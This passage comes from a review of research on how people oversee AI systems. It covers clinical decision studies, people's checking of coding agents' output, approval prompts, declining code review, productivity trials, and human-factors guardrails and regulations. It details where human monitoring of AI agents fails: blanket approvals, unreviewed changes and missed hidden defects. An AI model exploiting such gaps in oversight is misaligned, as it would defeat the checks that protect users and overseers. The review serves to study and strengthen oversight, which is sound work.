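The 2024 analysis describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to find fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together only 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

The difference depends on what happens when the two disagree. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes. Together they are right in

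a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

of cases. This is more than a only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw. As the AI improves, it leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. The table shows how few right answers she can afford to change if she corrects half of its mistakes.

| AI's accuracy | Share of right answers she can change before she makes the result worse |
|---|---|
| 73% | 18.5% |
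| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A hospital might still want a doctor to review an AI's answers even if she lowers overall accuracy, because accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. A doctor who makes three minor answers wrong but prevents one fatal dose has done more good than harm.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives similar conditions and applies them to seven clinical studies. Doctors first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The last two columns below come from the published counts of each combination of right and wrong answers.

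| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctors kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Doctors kept a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Bleeding risk, bowel video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Inflammation, bowel video | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
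| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

Only the last three combinations did better than both the doctors alone and the AI alone, and in those three the doctors were already at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four studies, doctors lost accuracy mainly because they kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right, which is underuse. Campagner and colleagues suggest that these four combinations fell into a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts do not fit that explanation well, because doctors who had the right answer nearly always kept it when the AI was wrong.

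This suggests a drawback to having people decide before they see the advice, which reduced deference in Xu and colleagues' skin study. A doctor who has already chosen an answer may be more likely to resist good advice as well as bad. None of the seven studies compared deciding before seeing the advice with deciding after, so they cannot show how large the drawback is.

When the AI knows more than the person, extra checking may not help either. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people without specialist knowledge judged a language model's answers, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. In the other, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. Reading the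 arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but neither the arguments nor the model's guidance on how to research its claims gave an overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone. Part of this gain probably came from people answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. That is a sensible division of work, but it will help less as models become able to answer nearly every question their users can.

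### Checking an agent's work

People who use a coding agent have to judge a finished program they did not write. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed an automatic test, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

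Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most had checked the code, but often in a way that could not reveal the defect.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
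| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

(They fixed two more without a targeted check.) In one task, for example, a program meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

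The result complicates the older account of automation bias, in which people accept wrong advice mainly because they don't check it. Participants in the life-support experiments had a fixed set of readings to open, but programmers have to work out what could be wrong. Telling them to check would not be enough, since people already checked in 65 of the 71 tasks. Skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

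Another result resembles the older finding that people check more after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, which suggests that the effect can fade after a single success. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and visible failures did not improve detection overall.

The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Practice may explain some of the rise. The share also varied by task, from 8% in one to 75% in another, so a different set of defects could have given a very different total. No group wrote the programs by hand, so the experiment does not show whether people would have left fewer defects without the agent.

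### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. It also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which Sheridan called supervisory control.

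A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. A user who reads every request and refuses only the ten harmful ones approves 99% of them, while a user who approves everything without looking approves 100%. The two rates are almost the same, even though only the first user stops the harmful actions.

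To tell them apart, researchers need requests that people ought to refuse, such as one to delete files unrelated to the task, made in a test copy where it can do no harm. They could then compare refusal rates for these requests and safe ones. Busy users may stop checking prompts that rarely matter, as with alarms for rare dangers.

### When agents produce more than people can review

Software companies normally have a second programmer review each proposed change, known as a pull request, before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this review process at one company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical head set a goal of doubling the number of changes merged per engineer.

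After ten months, the company was close to its target and labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review expanded. If the number of merged changes doubled from 100 to 200, the number that no person had reviewed would rise from 11 to 64.

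Even so, developers reversed or repaired merged changes about as often as before. This is the best evidence that the missing reviews did little harm. Automated reviewers may have caught the problems people used to catch, or people may have been right to skip reviewing simple changes. But these figures include only problems that somebody notices, and a hidden defect like the one with refunds could go unnoticed for months. He and colleagues also studied only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them.

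Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use.

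That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor a suitable weight, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The rate fell below 30% for the heavily automated contributors, labelled "fleet operators" in the analysis. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of the difference.

When people do review AI-written code, they may have to work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The AI-generated code may have been worse, or the reviewers may have been more careful with it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such records reveal little about how much individual reviewers trust a change at first, or what evidence they want before they accept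 it. A count of reviews also does not show what reviewers took in, just as a record of where pilots look does not show what they took in.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI system helps them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, looks back on a trial it ran from February to June 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

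The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 40%). Dubach (2026) notes that they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They may have judged by effort instead of time, since waiting for an agent is less tiring than writing code. Endsley similarly found that people are poor judges of their own awareness.

The slowdown result is now out of date. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and its data suggested an average speed-up of about 6%. But METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Suppose half of all developers would save 40% of their time with AI but refuse to join, while the other half would save 5% and agree to join. The trial would find a saving of 5%, although the true average is 22.5%.

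METR has since concluded that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The earlier gap is still a good reason not to rely on surveys in which people estimate the benefit themselves.

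Faster coding can also have only a modest effect on the whole job. Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25% to 35% of software development. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI doubles its speed, the total time falls by 15%. The saving shrinks if reviewers have to spend longer on each change.

### What would show that the older findings do not transfer?

The older findings make predictions about AI agents that could turn out to be wrong.

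| Older finding | Result that would count against it for AI agents |
|---|---|
| People catch a smaller share of errors as a system becomes more reliable | Users catch as large a share when an agent errs in 1% of tasks as when it errs in 10% |
| More automation makes it harder to recover from a failure | After months of use, people who delegated whole tasks repair a failure as well as people who did part of the work themselves |
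| Trust lags behind changes in performance | Users adjust how often they check within a few tasks of an update |
| When the AI is better at a decision, a person usually lowers its accuracy | People who choose the final answer regularly beat an AI that is better than they are |

Small experiments could not settle these questions. If each person encountered one error, researchers would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 40% from one of 30%. With an agent that errs in 1% of tasks, each group would need to complete about 36,000 tasks to encounter that many errors.

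The experiments so far provide little evidence about how people supervise an agent that rarely fails. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks. Companies that run agents already have enough users and tasks to study this. They would need to plant known errors in test copies of real work, because their ordinary records don't show the errors that everyone missed.

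## How can this research inform guardrails for AI?

The research gives lawmakers good reason to require developers to test AI systems with the people who will use them, and to include cases where the system fails. It gives them less reason to require explanations, and no experiment can settle who should pay when a system harms someone. The best-known list of guardrails from human-factors specialists covers testing, explanations and liability, so lawmakers have to judge each item separately.

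### Eleven recommendations

In October 2023 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) published a policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. The first four of its eleven recommendations apply to all AI systems, and the rest apply only where failures can endanger people, as in flying, driving and healthcare. HFES presented the recommendations as a way to protect people from harm and linked them to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the Biden White House.

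In 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan. HFES sent the same eleven recommendations in *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*, but now presented them as a way to advance American leadership. It removed all but one of the references to the Bill of Rights, leaving the one in the passage on bias. It also added a business argument, citing a McKinsey study in which companies with strong user-centred design outperformed their competitors by as much as two to one. That comparison is weak support for the guardrails, because successful companies can also afford to spend more on design.

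HFES went further in *The AI Danger In the Making* (March 2026), urging Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications such as defence, aviation and healthcare unless it has safeguards and has passed careful testing. It was responding to a dispute in which, by its account, the US government punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI without constraints. HFES argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for such work, though some of the studies it cites for this tested chatbots that newer models have long since replaced. It also argues that people oversee AI poorly. Better models won't necessarily solve that problem, since people tend to check a reliable system less.

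HFES has an interest in the outcome because it represents more than 3,000 people, many of whom design and test systems for a living, and laws based on its recommendations would create work for them. It has also written to a House committee in support of a bill to address shortages of workers in trustworthy AI. Endsley, who wrote or co-wrote seven of the 2023 statement's 53 references, is president of the consultancy SA Technologies. In a 2024 commentary for Federal News Network, she presented a shorter list of seven guardrails that leaves out developer liability and fraud. HFES's interest is a reason to compare its recommendations with evidence it did not select, though it doesn't make them wrong.

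### How strong is the case for each recommendation?

The grades below show how strong the evidence is that each rule would help people work safely with AI. A rule with a low grade may still be worth having for other reasons.

| Recommendation | Finding it rests on | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label AI output and identify its sources | People relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it gave sources | Mixed: some support for sources, little for the label |
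| 2. Label false content as fake, and treat violations as fraud | None about how people work with AI | Legal or moral judgement |
| 3. Expose and eliminate bias, and disclose a system's limits | Clinicians did worse with a biased model, and explanations did not reliably protect them | Well supported for removing bias, mixed for disclosure |
| 4. Make developers liable for how their systems perform | People often miss errors they are supposed to catch | Legal or moral judgement |
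| 5. Explain each output in terms the user understands | Explanations often make people accept more advice, right or wrong | Mixed |
| 6. Show the system's state, limits and confidence during use, and report accidents to government | Confidence displays helped pilots, but results for transparency in general vary | Mixed, strongest for confidence |
| 7. Test with representative users, including failures | People often miss failures, and remedies that seem sensible may not help | Well supported |
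| 8. Alert people clearly and in time when they must act | Requests to take over shorten drivers' responses, but frequent false alarms slow people down | Well supported if most alerts are true |
| 9. Return to a safe state when the system fails | Some drivers take over far too slowly to prevent a crash | Well supported where a safe state exists |
| 10. Train users, and again after every update | Experiencing failures in training helps, while instructions to check do little | Mixed |
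| 11. Certify autonomous systems as at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people | People are a poor backup for a system that leaves them little to do | Well supported for testing; the threshold is a judgement |

There is a strong case for testing with users, partly because designers are often wrong about what will help. The "Verify" prompt, the second person and the explanation all seemed sensible until researchers tested them. Jamieson and Skraaning dispute the lumberjack effect, but their results also support testing. If general models predict little about how crews perform in a real plant, developers have to test crews on the actual system.

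The recommendation on alerts does not cover false alarms, so a developer could comply with it by installing an alarm that sounds 54 times for every patient in danger. A better rule would also require a minimum share of alerts to be true, or limit the number of false alerts per shift.

The advice to return to a safe state works well for a car that can stop at the roadside. It is harder to apply to an aircraft in flight, or to an infusion pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, because stopping the pump could kill the patient. Developers therefore have to define the safe state for each use, and sometimes there isn't one.

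HFES recommends new training each time a developer updates the software, but its explanation refers only to updates that affect how the AI behaves. Limiting training to those updates is more sensible. Many products change every few weeks, and a nurse who had to take a course after every minor fix would soon stop paying attention to the courses.

The standard for autonomous systems involves a choice about acceptable risk that crash data alone can't settle. Suppose experienced, unimpaired drivers have 1.0 crashes per million kilometres, and all drivers together, including drunk and tired ones, have 1.5. An automated car with 1.2 would fail HFES's test, although replacing the average driver with it would prevent a fifth of crashes. Some people would still refuse to let a company deploy a car that drives worse than a careful person.

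Liability is a similar case. Experiments can show that nurses often miss a pump's errors, which is a good reason not to put all the blame on the nurse, but not how the developer and the hospital should share the cost. If the developer always paid, a hospital would have less reason to keep enough staff on the ward at night.

### Do the citations support the claims?

HFES claims that transparency has been shown to "significantly reduce poor performance outcomes", citing a textbook that Wickens co-wrote and van de Merwe and colleagues' review of 17 experiments. But the reviewers called the effect promising and found that it varied with the task, so HFES's claim is firmer and more general than the review's findings.

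It also left out contrary evidence from its own journal. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reported three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Crews performed better in the first two, where the displays showed what individual controllers, protections and automatic programs were doing. The benefit did not appear in the third, where automation took over whole procedures and had its own display. AI agents are more like the automation in the third experiment, which is a reason for caution about applying the transparency principle to them.

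Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning system. Showing the students the reasons for the system's conclusions, as a graph, a set of rules or both, had no detectable benefit for their performance, trust, workload or decisions to rely on the system.

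Rajabiyazdi then searched for other experiments and found 46 that met the criteria, 30 of which measured task performance. One analysis in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten of them and could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. But many reports lacked the data needed for pooling, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias. The inconclusive average also doesn't rule out an effect. Sargent, Walters and Wickens reviewed 81 studies and reached a more favourable conclusion about transparency.

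The results probably differ because "transparency" covers many kinds of information and not everyone can use all of it. Bhaskara, in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, found that the most transparent version of a system did not always give the best outcome. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human* (2025) found that greater transparency helped people with more attention control, the ability to direct one's attention, use the automation more accurately, but did not help people with less. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that extra information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision. This is a problem for designers who want to show people the evidence without a recommendation.

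A developer could meet a general duty of transparency with a crowded screen that helps hardly anyone. It would be safer to require a result, such as users being able to tell which of the system's answers are doubtful, and let developers work out how to achieve it.

HFES also says that several studies have demonstrated the benefits of explainable AI, and it cites three. In one of them, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people worked with a software-controlled partner to build an 89-part house in the game Minecraft. The partner could gather materials and craft items, but only the person could build. Some people saw a short phrase describing what the partner was doing, and others saw the full decision tree it used to choose its actions.

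In a separate study, 48 people watched recordings of the game that stopped every two minutes for questions. Explanations helped them understand the partner's decisions and predict its next actions. But when people played the game, only novices did better with explanations, though the more detailed kind could overload them. Experts did worse. Paleja and colleagues concluded that attending to the explanations hurt experts' performance more than the information helped it.

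Another study on HFES's list tested how well 32 people predicted conflicts between aircraft. Those who saw how much the conditions varied made better judgements than those who saw only the automation's estimate. They benefited from information about the task rather than an explanation of the system's reasoning. So two of the three citations give only qualified support. The Minecraft result does support HFES's recommendation to fit explanations to the user.

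HFES overstates its case when it says "little data exists" to show that AI improves safety by eliminating human error. HFES treats research on older automation as evidence of AI's dangers, so it should count the benefits of that automation too. For example, automatic emergency braking has roughly halved crashes into the vehicle ahead. Carmakers and the US regulator had already published that figure when HFES repeated its claim in 2025.

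### Turning a finding into a test

HFES wants developers to show that operators can detect failures and take over in time. It does not say how many operators they should test or how many misses are acceptable. A regulator could be more exact and require, for example, the developer of a system that sets drug doses to show, with 95% confidence, that nurses miss fewer than 10% of its dangerous errors.

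The simplest test counts only if nobody misses an error. Suppose nurses really do miss 10%. Each nurse then has a 0.9 chance of catching the error she meets, and the chance that 29 nurses all catch theirs is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

This is below 5%, so 29 trials without a miss are enough to rule out a miss rate of 10% or more at the required confidence. With 28 trials the chance would be 0.052, just too high. In general, to rule out a miss rate of m, the number of trials n has to be at least

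ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The trials have to be independent, so the developer needs 29 different nurses, each facing a first failure, not five nurses who each face six. Current practice is less demanding. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on medical devices recommends at least 15 people from each group of users for the final usability test. These tests are mainly for finding problems, and 15 trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 18%.

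A test that allows no misses will often fail good systems. If nurses miss only 2% of errors when using a system, it has a 56% chance of passing a test with 29 trials. A test with 61 trials that allows up to two misses requires the same standard of proof, but that system would pass it 88% of the time. The regulator has to fix the number of trials in advance, because otherwise a developer could repeat the test until the system passed by chance.

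Many of the systems in earlier experiments would have failed this test. Students in Skitka's flying task missed 41% of the events their aid did not announce. At that rate, the chance of 29 trials without a miss is about one in four million. A hospital may still be able to use a system that fails, but it shouldn't count a nurse's approval as the main protection against a wrong dose.

The developer should also have to show that nurses rarely stop correct doses, or nurses could pass the test by rejecting everything.

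Even then, such a test has limits, because a nurse who spends a day in a simulator may be much more alert than one who has used the same pump for a year without trouble. Hospitals could partly address this if, after introducing the system, they kept planting errors in test copies where no patient can be harmed. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners notice.

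The developer can also plant only errors that someone has thought of, and may stage them too simply. Boeing used a simulator to check how pilots would respond if a flight-control function on its 737 MAX pushed the nose down by mistake. According to the NTSB's 2019 review, Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause this, which would also have set off several other alerts. Two crews faced those alerts in real flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A regulator should therefore have someone other than the developer choose at least some of the errors to plant.

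Finally, the result applies only to the version the nurses used. Testing 29 new nurses after every minor change would be impractical, so the rule would have to define which changes require a new test.

### What existing rules make developers demonstrate

Lawmakers and regulators have already written some of this research into rules. The three below ask developers for very different kinds of proof.

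| Rule | What the developer must show | Does it call for tests with users? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People can understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk system, and stay aware of automation bias | It sets no test of how many errors overseers catch |
| 14 CFR 25.1302, for US airliners | Trained crews can safely do every task the equipment is for, and can manage foreseeable errors | Often, but manufacturers can also use analysis or similarity to an earlier design |
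| NUREG-0711, for US nuclear plants | The developer considered operators at every stage of design, and crews can run the finished control room | Yes, in a realistic simulator and with failures |

*Article 14*, as the European Commission summarises it, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. These include systems used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, and AI in products such as medical devices. The article is unusual because it names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of it.

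Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about these errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. A developer can warn about automation bias in the manual, but cannot control whether a hospital gives one doctor 20 or 200 outputs to check. Another article of the Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

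Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter here for the same reason that two nurses who sign for a dose should each check it themselves.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause in regulation. Regulators could use the extra time to decide what evidence of effective oversight they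 will accept.

The aviation rule requires more. Since 2013, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner has had to show that its controls and displays suit the crew's tasks, and that its equipment behaves in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and lets the crew intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews deal with the kinds of errors they can reasonably be expected to make. These requirements closely match what Sarter and Woods learned about mode confusion. They came 17 years after a 1996 Federal Aviation Administration team report on the problems between crews and automated flight decks.

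A language model would have difficulty meeting the rule's requirement for predictable behaviour. The rule also excludes skill errors in manual flying, so it leaves fading skills to those who train pilots.

NUREG-0711 is the most thorough of the three. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use this guide to review how a company has dealt with human factors, though companies may propose other ways of meeting the underlying regulations. The 2012 edition has twelve parts, starting with planning and a review of problems at earlier plants. Later parts cover how the company divides work between people and machines, the design of the control room, procedures and training. Crews then test the whole system in a simulator. The company should not use its own designers as test crews, or pick crews because they are especially good. The last part is a programme for monitoring operators' performance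 once the plant is running, which covers the months of routine use that a short test leaves out.

This approach suits a plant that takes years to build and then changes slowly. A company that updates a chatbot every month could not repeat all twelve parts each time. It could still do some of them with little extra work, such as keeping designers out of the test group and continuing to measure users' performance after release.

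Nobody has compared similar systems with and without these rules, so it's hard to know how much each one improves safety. Airliners and nuclear plants have good safety records, but they also have highly trained staff, accident investigators and many other regulations.

### Can requiring human oversight do harm?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in 2022 that policies calling for people to oversee algorithms used by governments can make things worse. He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't do what the policies expect of them, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He argued that the policies can therefore give officials false confidence that a flawed algorithm is safe to adopt, and let agencies and the companies that sell the algorithms escape responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

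The first objection fits much of the evidence on automation bias. An invented example shows how the second could follow from it. A hospital will not accept a diagnostic system that gets more than 1% of cases wrong, so it would normally reject a new one that gets 5% wrong. But the law requires a doctor to review every diagnosis, and the hospital buys the system because it expects her to catch 90% of the mistakes, which would leave 0.5%. In practice she catches 40%, so 3% of patients get a wrong diagnosis, three times the hospital's limit. Her review made the system safer than it would have been alone, but the hospital bought the system only because it overestimated how many mistakes she would catch.

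The fatal Uber crash in Arizona shows how blame can fall on the overseer. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her inattention contributed to the crash, but Uber had given her a job that people tend to do badly.

HFES's *Advocacy and Public Policy* includes a 2022 statement about a Tennessee nurse who was convicted after she gave a patient the wrong drug and the patient died. HFES argued that punishing a well-meaning nurse does not fix the problems in the system around her. HFES applies the same reasoning to AI in its recommendation on developer liability.

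One possible reply to Green is that laws need not rely on oversight alone. The EU AI Act also has requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, so an overseer is not supposed to make up for a bad system. This is a fair answer to the claim that oversight rules necessarily legitimise flawed systems, but it is less reassuring if most developers assess their own compliance, as the Act generally lets developers of stand-alone systems do.

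Another reply is that people do more than catch errors. If an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, they may want a person to hear their appeal, consider unusual circumstances and take responsibility for the decision. An official could do this well even if she missed most of the algorithm's routine mistakes. This supports a right of appeal, but it does not justify relying on the same official to keep the system accurate.

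A third reply is that oversight sometimes works. Doctors and AI together did better on spine X-rays than either did alone, and people ignored fewer alarms when they could check the underlying data. Green could accept this. He proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight will work, and then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. The disagreement is mainly about who has the burden of proof. Green's objection applies if an agency can assume that oversight works until someone shows otherwise, but it has much less force if the agency must first pass something like the 29-nurse test.

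### Have developers and governments taken up the research?

Several AI companies have adopted concepts from human-factors research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it warned in the system card, a document on the model's risks, that false answers can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users come to trust it. This warning resembles Endsley's automation conundrum. In 2019 a team led by Microsoft researchers published 18 guidelines for designing AI products, which include telling users what a system can do and how well. The team had 49 designers check the guidelines against 20 products to test whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, but did not test whether products that follow them are safer. Anthropic has published data on how often users approve its coding agent's requests, and helped produce Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning.

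The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of generative AI in its voluntary 2024 guidance. HFES has joined a NIST consortium on AI safety, as AuntMinnie reports in *HFES accepted into federal AI consortium*. The institute behind the consortium is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Academies reviewed human-AI teaming for the Air Force in 2021 and returned to the subject at a workshop recorded in *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Speakers there discussed a shared way to classify AI harms and incidents, which would make the accident reports that HFES recommends easier to compare.

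This influence has rarely extended to requirements. The White House's July 2025 AI plan did not require developers to follow any of HFES's eleven recommendations. The profession may be partly responsible, since *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as having been "strangely quiet" in debates about AI. HFES published its guardrails almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the month before that article appeared.

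Developers have adopted the field's vocabulary faster than its methods. They commonly publish how accurate a model is on its own, but hospitals can learn little from that about how many of the model's errors their doctors will catch. If developers planted errors in realistic work and published the share that users missed, hospitals could use that figure to decide how much to rely on a doctor's review.
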